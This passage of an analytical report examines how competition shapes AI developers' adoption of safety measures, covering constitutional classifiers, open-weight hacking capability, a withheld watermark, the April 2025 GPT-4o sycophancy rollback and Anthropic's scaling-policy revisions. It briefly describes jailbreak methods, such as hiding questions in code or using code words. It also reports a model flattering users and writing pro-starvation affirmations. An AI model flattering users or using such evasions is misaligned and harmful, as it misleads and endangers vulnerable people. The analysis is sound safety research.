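A company may ignore a technique even if it is competitive. Shlegeris suggested a simple model in which a company builds aligned AI if the pressure to use good techniques is greater than the inconvenience of using them. The pressure can come from the company's leaders and employees, as it does when companies spend money on animal welfare or the environment. He described three ways in which a company might fail to use an excellent technique that already exists:

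- The company didn't care. Shlegeris would be fairly surprised by this, because he thinks people could persuade almost all the existing companies to take easy precautions.
- The company cared somewhat, but the technique was too inconvenient. He thinks much of the point of applied alignment research is to prevent this.
- The technique was uncompetitive. Even a lot of pressure might then be insufficient.

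Shlegeris distinguishes inconvenience from the loss of usefulness in his safety-usefulness model. He imagines a technique that requires a company to write its training code in Haskell, a programming language that makes some errors less likely than Python does. Haskell isn't fundamentally worse for the purpose, but the company would be extremely reluctant to switch because the existing tools are all in Python. A technique might also be inconvenient because it needs an independent team whose warnings the company takes seriously, or skills that the company lacks. Shlegeris had the impression that machine learning researchers use human raters too little because dealing with them is annoying.

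### Human feedback

Training on human feedback spread through the industry even though it depends on human raters. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper describes how the company applied it to GPT-3, then its main language model. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, which GPT-3 learned to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 to give answers that the second model scored highly.

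This training improved the product so much that raters preferred the answers of a small model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

The OpenAI researchers found an alignment tax. After training on feedback, the model did worse than the original on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They recovered most of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original text-prediction training into the new training. They wanted the tax to be low because they thought developers might not adopt a technique with a high one.

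OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for its customers in January 2022, and trained ChatGPT in a similar way later that year. This is weak evidence that developers will make sacrifices for safety, since OpenAI gave up very little and got a product that people wanted to use. The method aligns a model only with what its raters approve of, and training on user approval can teach the model to flatter users.

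### Filters for dangerous requests

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are a better test of how much a company will give up for safety, because most customers gain nothing from them. These models check requests and answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that get past a model's safety training on most questions in a dangerous subject.

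Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a list of rules, or "constitution", that describes permitted and forbidden content. They used a language model to write thousands of harmless and harmful examples based on the rules, then trained two classifiers on these examples. One classifier checks the request, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

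The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody found one that got the model to answer all ten test questions in even half the detail of an unprotected model. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which was too much for a commercial product.

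Sharma and colleagues then used smaller models as classifiers, added many more examples of harmless content and adjusted how readily the classifiers blocked an answer. The improved version cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. This version covered only chemical weapons. The improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic when it used the prototype's broader rules.

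Sharma and colleagues considered the improved version practical, but a year later some of the same researchers wrote that its costs had limited its use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also had to deal with two new kinds of attack. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question through a long piece of computer code and ask the model to reassemble it, or they could have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for dangerous chemicals.

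The developers first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request, which makes code words easier to recognise. This was safer but took 50% more computing. They then had a smaller classifier check every conversation and pass only the suspicious ones, about 10% of the total, to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the protected model already produces as it writes. The probe takes almost no extra computing, and it makes different mistakes from the larger classifier, so the two work better together.

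The table compares the four systems. A "serious weakness" here means an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the test questions.

| System | Computing, relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Refusals per million ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100% | 18.7 | 730 |
| One classifier reads request and answer | 150% | 8.9 | 380 |
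| Small classifier, then large | 27.8% | 8.8 | 360 |
| Probe, then large classifier with probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 500 |

Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses about 1% of the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the 2025 design refused only 0.073% of ordinary requests in the later tests, which makes the fall about a third. The saving in computing is much better supported, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is also close to 1%.

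Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing to run its models, earns $1.2 billion from them, and has no other expenses. Its profit is $200 million. The 2025 classifiers would add $237 million to its computing bill, turning that profit into a $37 million loss. The 2026 classifiers would add about $10 million, or 5% of its profit. A rival without classifiers could undercut the company easily in the first case but hardly at all in the second.

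Anthropic seems to have paid more than 1% at times. According to Longport, an investment platform, Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the classifiers raised the cost of running Anthropic's models by about 5%, which would be $50 million in this example. The 1% and 5% figures may refer to different models or versions. OpenAI has a similar system for biology, in which a fast classifier picks out conversations on the topic and a more expensive one examines them.

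Two leading competitors therefore pay for a safeguard that mainly protects outsiders. This is evidence against the view that competition always eliminates such measures, although both companies also have reputations to protect, and Anthropic developed its classifiers partly to meet its own published safety policy. A technical improvement also made the safeguard more than 20 times cheaper in about a year, which supports Christiano's approach. Some of the saving came from research on what happens inside models, which was not originally intended to reduce computing costs.

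### Hacking skills in an open model

Filters like Anthropic's work only while the developer runs the model. If a company publishes a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, users can leave the filters out. That company has to make the model itself less dangerous before release.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had noticed its model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. The company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. It removed both and kept the general programming tasks.

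Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model had three attempts to take control of each program. A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%.

The filtered model fails on 19% of tasks, up from 9.5% without filtering, but it is still very capable at hacking and solves the other 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the model's predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. The filtered model therefore kept about five-sixths of the improvement it would have made without filtering.

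Kimi K3.1 Pro still seems to program well despite the cuts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI agents that write and run code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 58.2%. To calculate the alignment tax, we would also need the unfiltered version's score on the same test. Some customers do lose something, because the skills that help an attacker break into a program also help its owner find the flaws first.

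Moonshot said it didn't want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). This standard depends on what competitors have already released. According to Maier, Moonshot defended the release partly by saying that closed models already available for at least three months were better at hacking. If every developer reasoned this way, each would avoid going first, but all could publish more dangerous models as the frontier advanced.

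DeepSeek had also reduced the value of Moonshot's restraint. Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% on Moonshot's test, so an attacker who wants an open model for hacking can use it instead. Without the cuts, Kimi would have been ahead of V4.1-Flash.

Moonshot may also have had legal reasons to be careful. AsiaOne reports that a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware and restricting tools that use AI to find software flaws. The case shows that a developer in a close race will give up some capability for safety, but few customers need the skill Moonshot gave up, and governments were about to regulate it.

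### The watermark that OpenAI held back

OpenAI built a text watermark for ChatGPT but did not release it. The watermark is a safeguard against misuse, such as cheating at school, rather than an alignment technique. According to TechSpot, it slightly changes how ChatGPT chooses words, leaving a pattern that readers don't notice but a detector can find. By August 2024, the watermark had been ready for about a year while people inside the company argued over whether to release it.

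The *Wall Street Journal* obtained internal documents on the dispute, which Willison (2024) quotes. In April 2023, OpenAI commissioned a survey in which people around the world supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. OpenAI also surveyed ChatGPT users that month, and 69% expected false accusations of using AI, while nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival product didn't.

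The survey question named the rival, so the answers are more direct evidence of competitive pressure than most research on the subject can provide. Respondents may not act as they say they would, but a company could reasonably worry about losing even a tenth of its users.

OpenAI had other reasons for hesitating. It confirmed the watermark's existence after the *Journal*'s report and said the method was highly accurate and survived light paraphrasing, but people could defeat it by translating the text or having another AI rewrite it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT written content* adds that the company feared the tool might be biased against non-native English speakers. OpenAI had withdrawn an earlier detector after seven months because it missed too much AI text and wrongly flagged human writing.

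These reasons are hard to separate from competition. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, points out that a watermark might make sense if ChatGPT were the only product of its kind. When there are several, a determined cheat can switch to one without a watermark, so the measure drives customers away from OpenAI and is less useful to teachers because it catches fewer people.

The watermark was at least partly uncompetitive in Shlegeris's terms, but measuring computing power would not have shown this. A watermarked ChatGPT could have been just as capable and about as easy to train, and might have passed both of Hubinger's tests. OpenAI worried that some customers preferred a product without the safeguard.

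### Techniques that leave no record

Human feedback, the 2026 classifiers and Moonshot's filtering did little harm to the products they protect, while OpenAI held back a watermark that threatened to drive away customers. This fits the view that developers adopt safety techniques that do little harm to their business and avoid those that do more, but four cases can't establish it. Companies publish papers and announcements about the techniques they use but rarely announce the ones they reject. The watermark became public only because a newspaper obtained internal documents.

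This is survivorship bias. Suppose a company considered 20 cheap techniques and adopted five, and considered five costly ones and adopted none. Someone who saw only the five adopted techniques might conclude that a cheap technique is very likely to be adopted, although the company adopted only a quarter of the cheap ones. If researchers had proposed only cheap techniques, the company could have adopted the same five, so someone who saw only those five couldn't tell whether cost affects adoption.

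Adoption can also reduce a technique's drawbacks. Cunningham and colleagues' paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, who worked on the classifiers because the company wanted to use them. A technique that no company wants doesn't get this work, so it keeps the drawbacks of its first prototype. If Anthropic had stopped in 2025 with a classifier that refused 44% of ordinary traffic, people might now cite classifiers as an example of an impractical safeguard.

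Low cost may not last, either, and some researchers worry that competition will favour models whose reasoning people can't read.

Following a list made before the outcomes were known, such as Hubinger's eleven proposals, would give better evidence. An outside researcher could ask each company which proposals it tried, how much they cost and why it stopped using any that it dropped, then sort the answers by Shlegeris's three reasons. The researcher would need to add a fourth category for techniques that didn't work, because a company that finds a safeguard too expensive has an interest in calling it ineffective.

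## The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI held back its watermark partly because users said they might leave. In April 2025 the company again paid close attention to what users liked, and released a version of ChatGPT that had done well in a small user trial. It withdrew that version within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily.

Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as exploiting the quirks of human judges so that an answer looks better without being better. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT said the idea had potential. More worryingly, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, when a user who pretended to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, ChatGPT wrote them.

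### From release to withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

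OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a much fuller one on 2 May. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that the restored version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. But the March version was better at mathematics, science and coding than its predecessors, and OpenAI didn't want to lose those gains.

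### How users' ratings entered training

When OpenAI trains ChatGPT with reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers by combining several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

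To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 10% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.76 to 0.63. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.64. The primary signal's scores are the same in both cases, but the flattering answer wins once users' ratings make up more than about 29% of the total.

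The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, and the company gave only an early assessment of their combined effect. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis by teams inside the company, who found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

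In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the problem, OpenAI blamed a focus on short-term feedback. A user clicks thumbs-up moments after reading an answer. Someone who enjoys being told their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after spending their savings on it, but the rating stays the same.

### The decision to release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested a handful of the best on a small number of users. The version that did best was called HH internally. The table shows what OpenAI knew about HH before release.

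| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best candidates |
| Trial on live users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Tone and behaviour | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
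| Sycophancy evaluation | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

OpenAI therefore had to decide whether its testers' subjective doubts were reason enough to withhold an update with good scores. It released the update because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called this the wrong decision.

The good result in the trial on live users added little evidence that the new reward signal had improved the model. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not it gives good advice.

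The trial also measured how often people came back. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the *Times* that tracking usage had been controversial inside OpenAI when it began in early 2023. By April 2025, the daily or weekly return rate had become an important measure of success. OpenAI defends the measure by arguing that people return to a product they find useful.

In autumn 2024, OpenAI and MIT surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since unhappy people may use ChatGPT more, but it makes frequent use a doubtful sign that the product is helping.

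OpenAI and three employees gave different accounts of how clearly staff had identified the problem. OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The employees told the *Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. These accounts could both be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a formal test result. But if the employees are right, the people who made the decision had a more specific warning available than OpenAI's account suggests.

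### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat faults in personality, reliability and honesty as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials looked good. Until then, it had mostly used its hallucination and deception tests to track progress. It also promised an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early, more weight on users' long-term satisfaction, and a choice of personalities.

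OpenAI did start testing for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% rarer with the fast model than with GPT-4o for free users, and 75% rarer for paying users.

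These are large improvements, although OpenAI measured them itself. If it graded the test answers the same way as the training answers, GPT-5 may partly have learned what scores well with the grader. This would be a milder version of the original problem, with an automatic grader in place of the users.

OpenAI kept some of its other promises too. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and mental health, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. By late November customers could choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce forbidden content in conversations resembling real traffic. This kind of test is more realistic, but it measures forbidden content rather than flattery.

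The promise to block launches is harder to check, because companies rarely announce that they have held back a model. The GPT-5 results don't specify a sycophancy score above which OpenAI would have delayed the release. A year later, the health and alignment chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have sections on mental health and deception, but no section title in those chapters includes sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the test and report the results elsewhere or not at all.

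Other developers' assistants have been sycophantic too. The AI Downside's *Why AI Agrees With You* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Anthropic found sycophancy in five leading assistants from different developers, and says that every major assistant still has the problem. However, the study predates the April update, and OpenAI's later figures compare only its own models. Together, the study and the figures suggest that sycophancy was common across the industry and that a developer can greatly reduce it, but they don't show which developers have done so.

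### Knowledge, testing and preference

A lack of technical knowledge explains relatively little of this episode. A researcher had identified the danger of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, had also said that the assistant exists to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as quoted by Fortune.

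OpenAI failed to foresee how several apparently harmless changes would combine. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) also reports that experts saw no easy fix for AI that is too eager to please. But even without a complete fix, OpenAI could have kept the previous version instead of releasing HH. Just over three months later, it released a much less sycophantic model.

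The lack of a sycophancy test explains more. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the release process. A test would have given the doubtful testers a number to weigh against the user trial's results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on sycophancy tests and mainly concluded that it had to speed up this work.

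Even so, a bad score might not have stopped the release. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, and they mostly didn't block launches. The company had also spent two years measuring how often users returned before it had a sycophancy test ready. This suggests the gap in testing came partly from OpenAI's priorities, though Anthropic's earlier test shows that a company selling a rival chatbot could choose differently.

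The most direct evidence is for OpenAI's preference for what users liked, which the company gave as its reason for going ahead. That preference had already shaped training through the thumbs-up signal. But OpenAI withdrew HH very quickly once users complained, so it was not determined to keep a flattering product no matter what. Part of its mistake was treating approval in a short trial as a good guide to what people would want from ChatGPT.

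The choice of replacement is harder to excuse. By then OpenAI knew that the March version was also too sycophantic, but restored it anyway to keep its other improvements. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days and some of these conversations began in March, so it can't account for all of them. The March version stayed in use for months, so it may have mattered more for people vulnerable to constant validation.

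### Whether a rival hurried the release

OpenAI doesn't mention a competitor's release schedule in either of its accounts, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't report that one influenced the April decision. They describe a more general pressure on OpenAI, which needed billions of dollars from investors, competed directly with companies such as Google, and had to keep increasing the number of people who used and paid for ChatGPT.

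Evidence of competition with rivals appears later in the record, after OpenAI had made the product safer. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, according to Newsday, Altman declared a "code red" and delayed other products to improve ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalisation.

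This shows that the person running the product believed reducing flattery had hurt the business. It doesn't show that OpenAI made its models more sycophantic again. The alignment tax here had little to do with computing power or ability, since GPT-5 was also a more capable model.

### What a threat model would have caught

A threat model that left out deployment pressure would have been enough to catch the fault in training. Cotra's Alex learns to please the judges who determine its reward, whether or not its developer has competitors. Someone who applied that reasoning to the April update could have predicted that giving users' ratings more weight would produce more flattery, and asked for a test.

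They would have missed why OpenAI released the model despite its testers' doubts. They would have had no reason to expect that return rates would count in the model's favour, or that the company would replace it with another sycophantic version. A threat model in which the only pressure came from a rival's lead would also have left out much of this, because even a monopolist earns more when customers keep coming back. Someone who considered that incentive would have expected the same bias in training and in the release decision, and might have insisted on at least one release test that didn't depend on the kind of approval the model had learned to win.

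## Anthropic's pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

Some AI developers have written down in advance which test results for dangerous abilities would make them stop. Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023 and promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, giving competition as the main reason.

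### The 2023 promise

Anthropic (2023) modelled the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on biosafety levels, the scheme Byrnes used in his comparison with virus laboratories. Each "AI Safety Level", or ASL, set a capability threshold and the safeguards needed for models beyond it. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or completed half the tasks in a test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help.

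Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would need security good enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal the model. It would then have experts try to get seriously dangerous help from the model, and could release it only if they failed.

Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed to have warnings trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. A model just below that level would therefore have about four times as much effective compute at its next test, less than the sixfold increase that would make it dangerous.

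If a test gave a warning and the security for the next level wasn't ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could continue if the test turned out to be too cautious. If the model was close to the threshold, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the model's weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

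Anthropic explicitly ruled out competition as a reason to loosen its rules, except in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, it would loosen them only after consulting governments, and only if its own AI could help with the defence. According to a footnote, Anthropic might lower a model's safety level if society's defences improved, but not because other companies' models were equally dangerous.

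In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies and called the pause commitment perhaps the most notable part of its own. It wrote that it was adopting the policy unilaterally and would like all frontier developers to follow.

### What Anthropic expected of rivals and governments

In announcing the 2026 version, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped in 2023 that other companies would copy the policy in a "race to the top". It had also expected the thresholds to create agreement about danger. When a model crossed one, Anthropic would add the safeguards itself and use the evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

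Anthropic knew that some later safeguards, such as stopping misuse by hostile states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one firm. It hoped that by the time it needed them, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. Its promise to pause unilaterally therefore rested on an expectation that it would have outside support when pausing became expensive.

METR, the nonprofit that developed the idea of such policies, had already considered what would happen if that expectation failed. In a 2023 post that Karnofsky (2026) quotes at length in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, METR warned that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones went ahead as fast as they could, which could even increase the risk. It suggested an escape clause for a company that had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The company could then keep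 scaling, but it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that doing so was no longer safe.

Karnofsky, who in 2022 wrote plans for a developer with a small lead over its competitors, worked with METR on the original idea for the policies. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of his main goals. He mainly wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give regulators something to build on.

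In October 2024, Anthropic added a broader escape clause in a footnote to version 2.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). The company wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. If it did lower them, it would also have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems had become, including its own, and invest heavily in making the case for regulation to the US government.

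OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025, in a revision of its Preparedness Framework. Under the clause, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's condition is narrower in one respect, since a rival must have released a system, whereas Anthropic could have acted when a rival was only close to a threshold.

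By the spring of 2025, two leading developers had each reserved the right to relax their safety measures if a competitor's were weaker. Neither clause specified how far the measures could be relaxed, or who outside the company would judge whether the condition had been met.

### The policy under strain

Anthropic's policy did change what the company built. In May 2025 the company activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including its constitutional classifiers. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time that January, thinks the company would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The classifiers needed cooperation from teams with other priorities, including the engineers who ran the product and the staff who handled customers' complaints about blocked requests. A public goal backed by the company's leaders made that cooperation easier to get.

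Anthropic had more trouble with security. Some people at the company believed that ASL-3 security should stop even a technically sophisticated employee with authorised access from stealing a model. On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. It argued that the relevant dangers did not depend much on theft by such people. That may be correct, but the company narrowed the standard just as it had to meet it. Karnofsky thinks the stricter version was unrealistic in the time available.

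It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models exist by the time such studies finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution, but because it was uncertain about the risk, it had a weak argument for asking other developers to do the same.

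A similar problem arose over AI that does AI research. In its log of policy updates on 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and depended on judgements that were "more subjective than we would like".

Such judgements worried Karnofsky. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have required safeguards that he thought no company could build in time, including protection from hackers working for states. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing those thresholds within two years. To comply, the company would have had to pause, possibly for years, or adopt security measures so restrictive that they had the same effect. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount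 of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

Under any commitment of this type, the company that runs the test also bears the penalty for failing it, so a harsher penalty gives it a stronger reason to find that the model passed. Outside testers with real authority might have solved this problem without weakening the penalty, but Anthropic had none.

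### What version 3.0 removed and added

Two weeks after the decision on Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, published as its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, so the Opus 4.6 decision didn't prompt it. The table compares the main provisions of version 3.0 with the earlier ones.

| Provision | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
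|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic won't train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable | No general duty to pause, only duties that depend on competitors |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting models from theft by states | Anthropic's own future requirement | A recommendation for the whole industry |
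| AI that automates AI research | Two thresholds, and a written case at the lower one that the company has mitigated the risks of misalignment | One higher threshold, at which Anthropic recommends that all developers make a strong safety argument |
| Less careful rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards in response | Anthropic starts from lower commitments and raises them if rivals are careful or far behind |
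| Plans for better safeguards | Broad standards, mostly undefined above ASL-3 | A public roadmap of specific goals, none of them binding |
| Reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report on all public models, and some internal ones, every three to six months |

Anthropic's reason is that total risk depends on every developer. Anthropic wrote that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

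The new policy therefore has separate columns for what Anthropic will do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. For an AI that could help a well-funded team make a new biological weapon worse than COVID-19, Anthropic recommends that any developer show that even skilled, well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal it. Anthropic itself promises to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to tell policymakers about the most worrying ways someone could make such a weapon. The difference between the columns is a rough public measure of how much more safety Anthropic thinks it could promise without competition.

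The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable. One was to build an internal system that finds ways around its classifiers at least as well as its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company completed this in October 2026, almost three months early. It had also launched research projects on unusually strong security and finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. These are useful, but none obviously required Anthropic to delay a model, so they don't show whether it would follow the roadmap if doing so conflicted with its release schedule.

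In its Risk Reports, Anthropic has to explain why it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may use what it calls a marginal risk analysis to argue that its own models add little to the danger other developers already pose. To see why this argument is tempting, suppose five companies each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe a year. The combined chance is about 9.6%, and it would fall only to about 7.8% if one company stopped. Each company could therefore truthfully report that it was responsible for less than two percentage points.

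Version 3.0 sets out a procedure for using this argument. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must report how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. This at least makes the argument visible, although nobody outside Anthropic's own governance has to approve the report.

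### How a lead changes Anthropic's duties

Appendix A of version 3.0 contains what remains of the pause commitment and covers three situations. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model currently means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic will do | Will it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
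| There is strong evidence that all competitors at this level, or about to reach it, can make such an argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it does so |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

Suppose Anthropic leads by six months and would need ten months to produce a strong safety argument. It would have to delay until its lead was no longer significant, and could then continue without the argument. This resembles Greenblatt's Plan C, in which the leading company uses its lead to work on safety. But Anthropic doesn't define "soon" or "significant". If it decided that a rival six months behind would "soon" catch up, it would not have to delay.

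The appendix also doesn't require Anthropic to pause in an ordinary close race. If a rival is a month behind and can't show that its model is safe, Anthropic may continue, even if all the other competitors are careful. This follows from the company's reasoning about pausing alone, but it means the commitment doesn't apply when developers are under the most pressure.

Other companies could adopt the same appendix and still race. Each would have to match the others only after those companies had shown that their models were safe, so one company would still have to go first. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the outcome could depend on what the companies expected of one another.

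Anthropic would also need to know a lot about its competitors. Karnofsky points out that it is very hard to learn how well rivals protect their models, or even how capable their unreleased models are. He describes the appendix as a signal of intentions rather than a serious attempt to solve the coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and drawbacks are both fairly small.

Anthropic has revised the policy four times since, but has not restored the general duty to pause. Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

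The July 2026 version, 3.4, keeps the three situations in Appendix A but changes the definition of "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. It also qualifies if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. For example, if a year's progress would normally be equivalent to a ninefold increase in effective compute, doubling the speed would make it equivalent to an 81-fold increase. AI that only kept progress from slowing down would not count, however much research it did.

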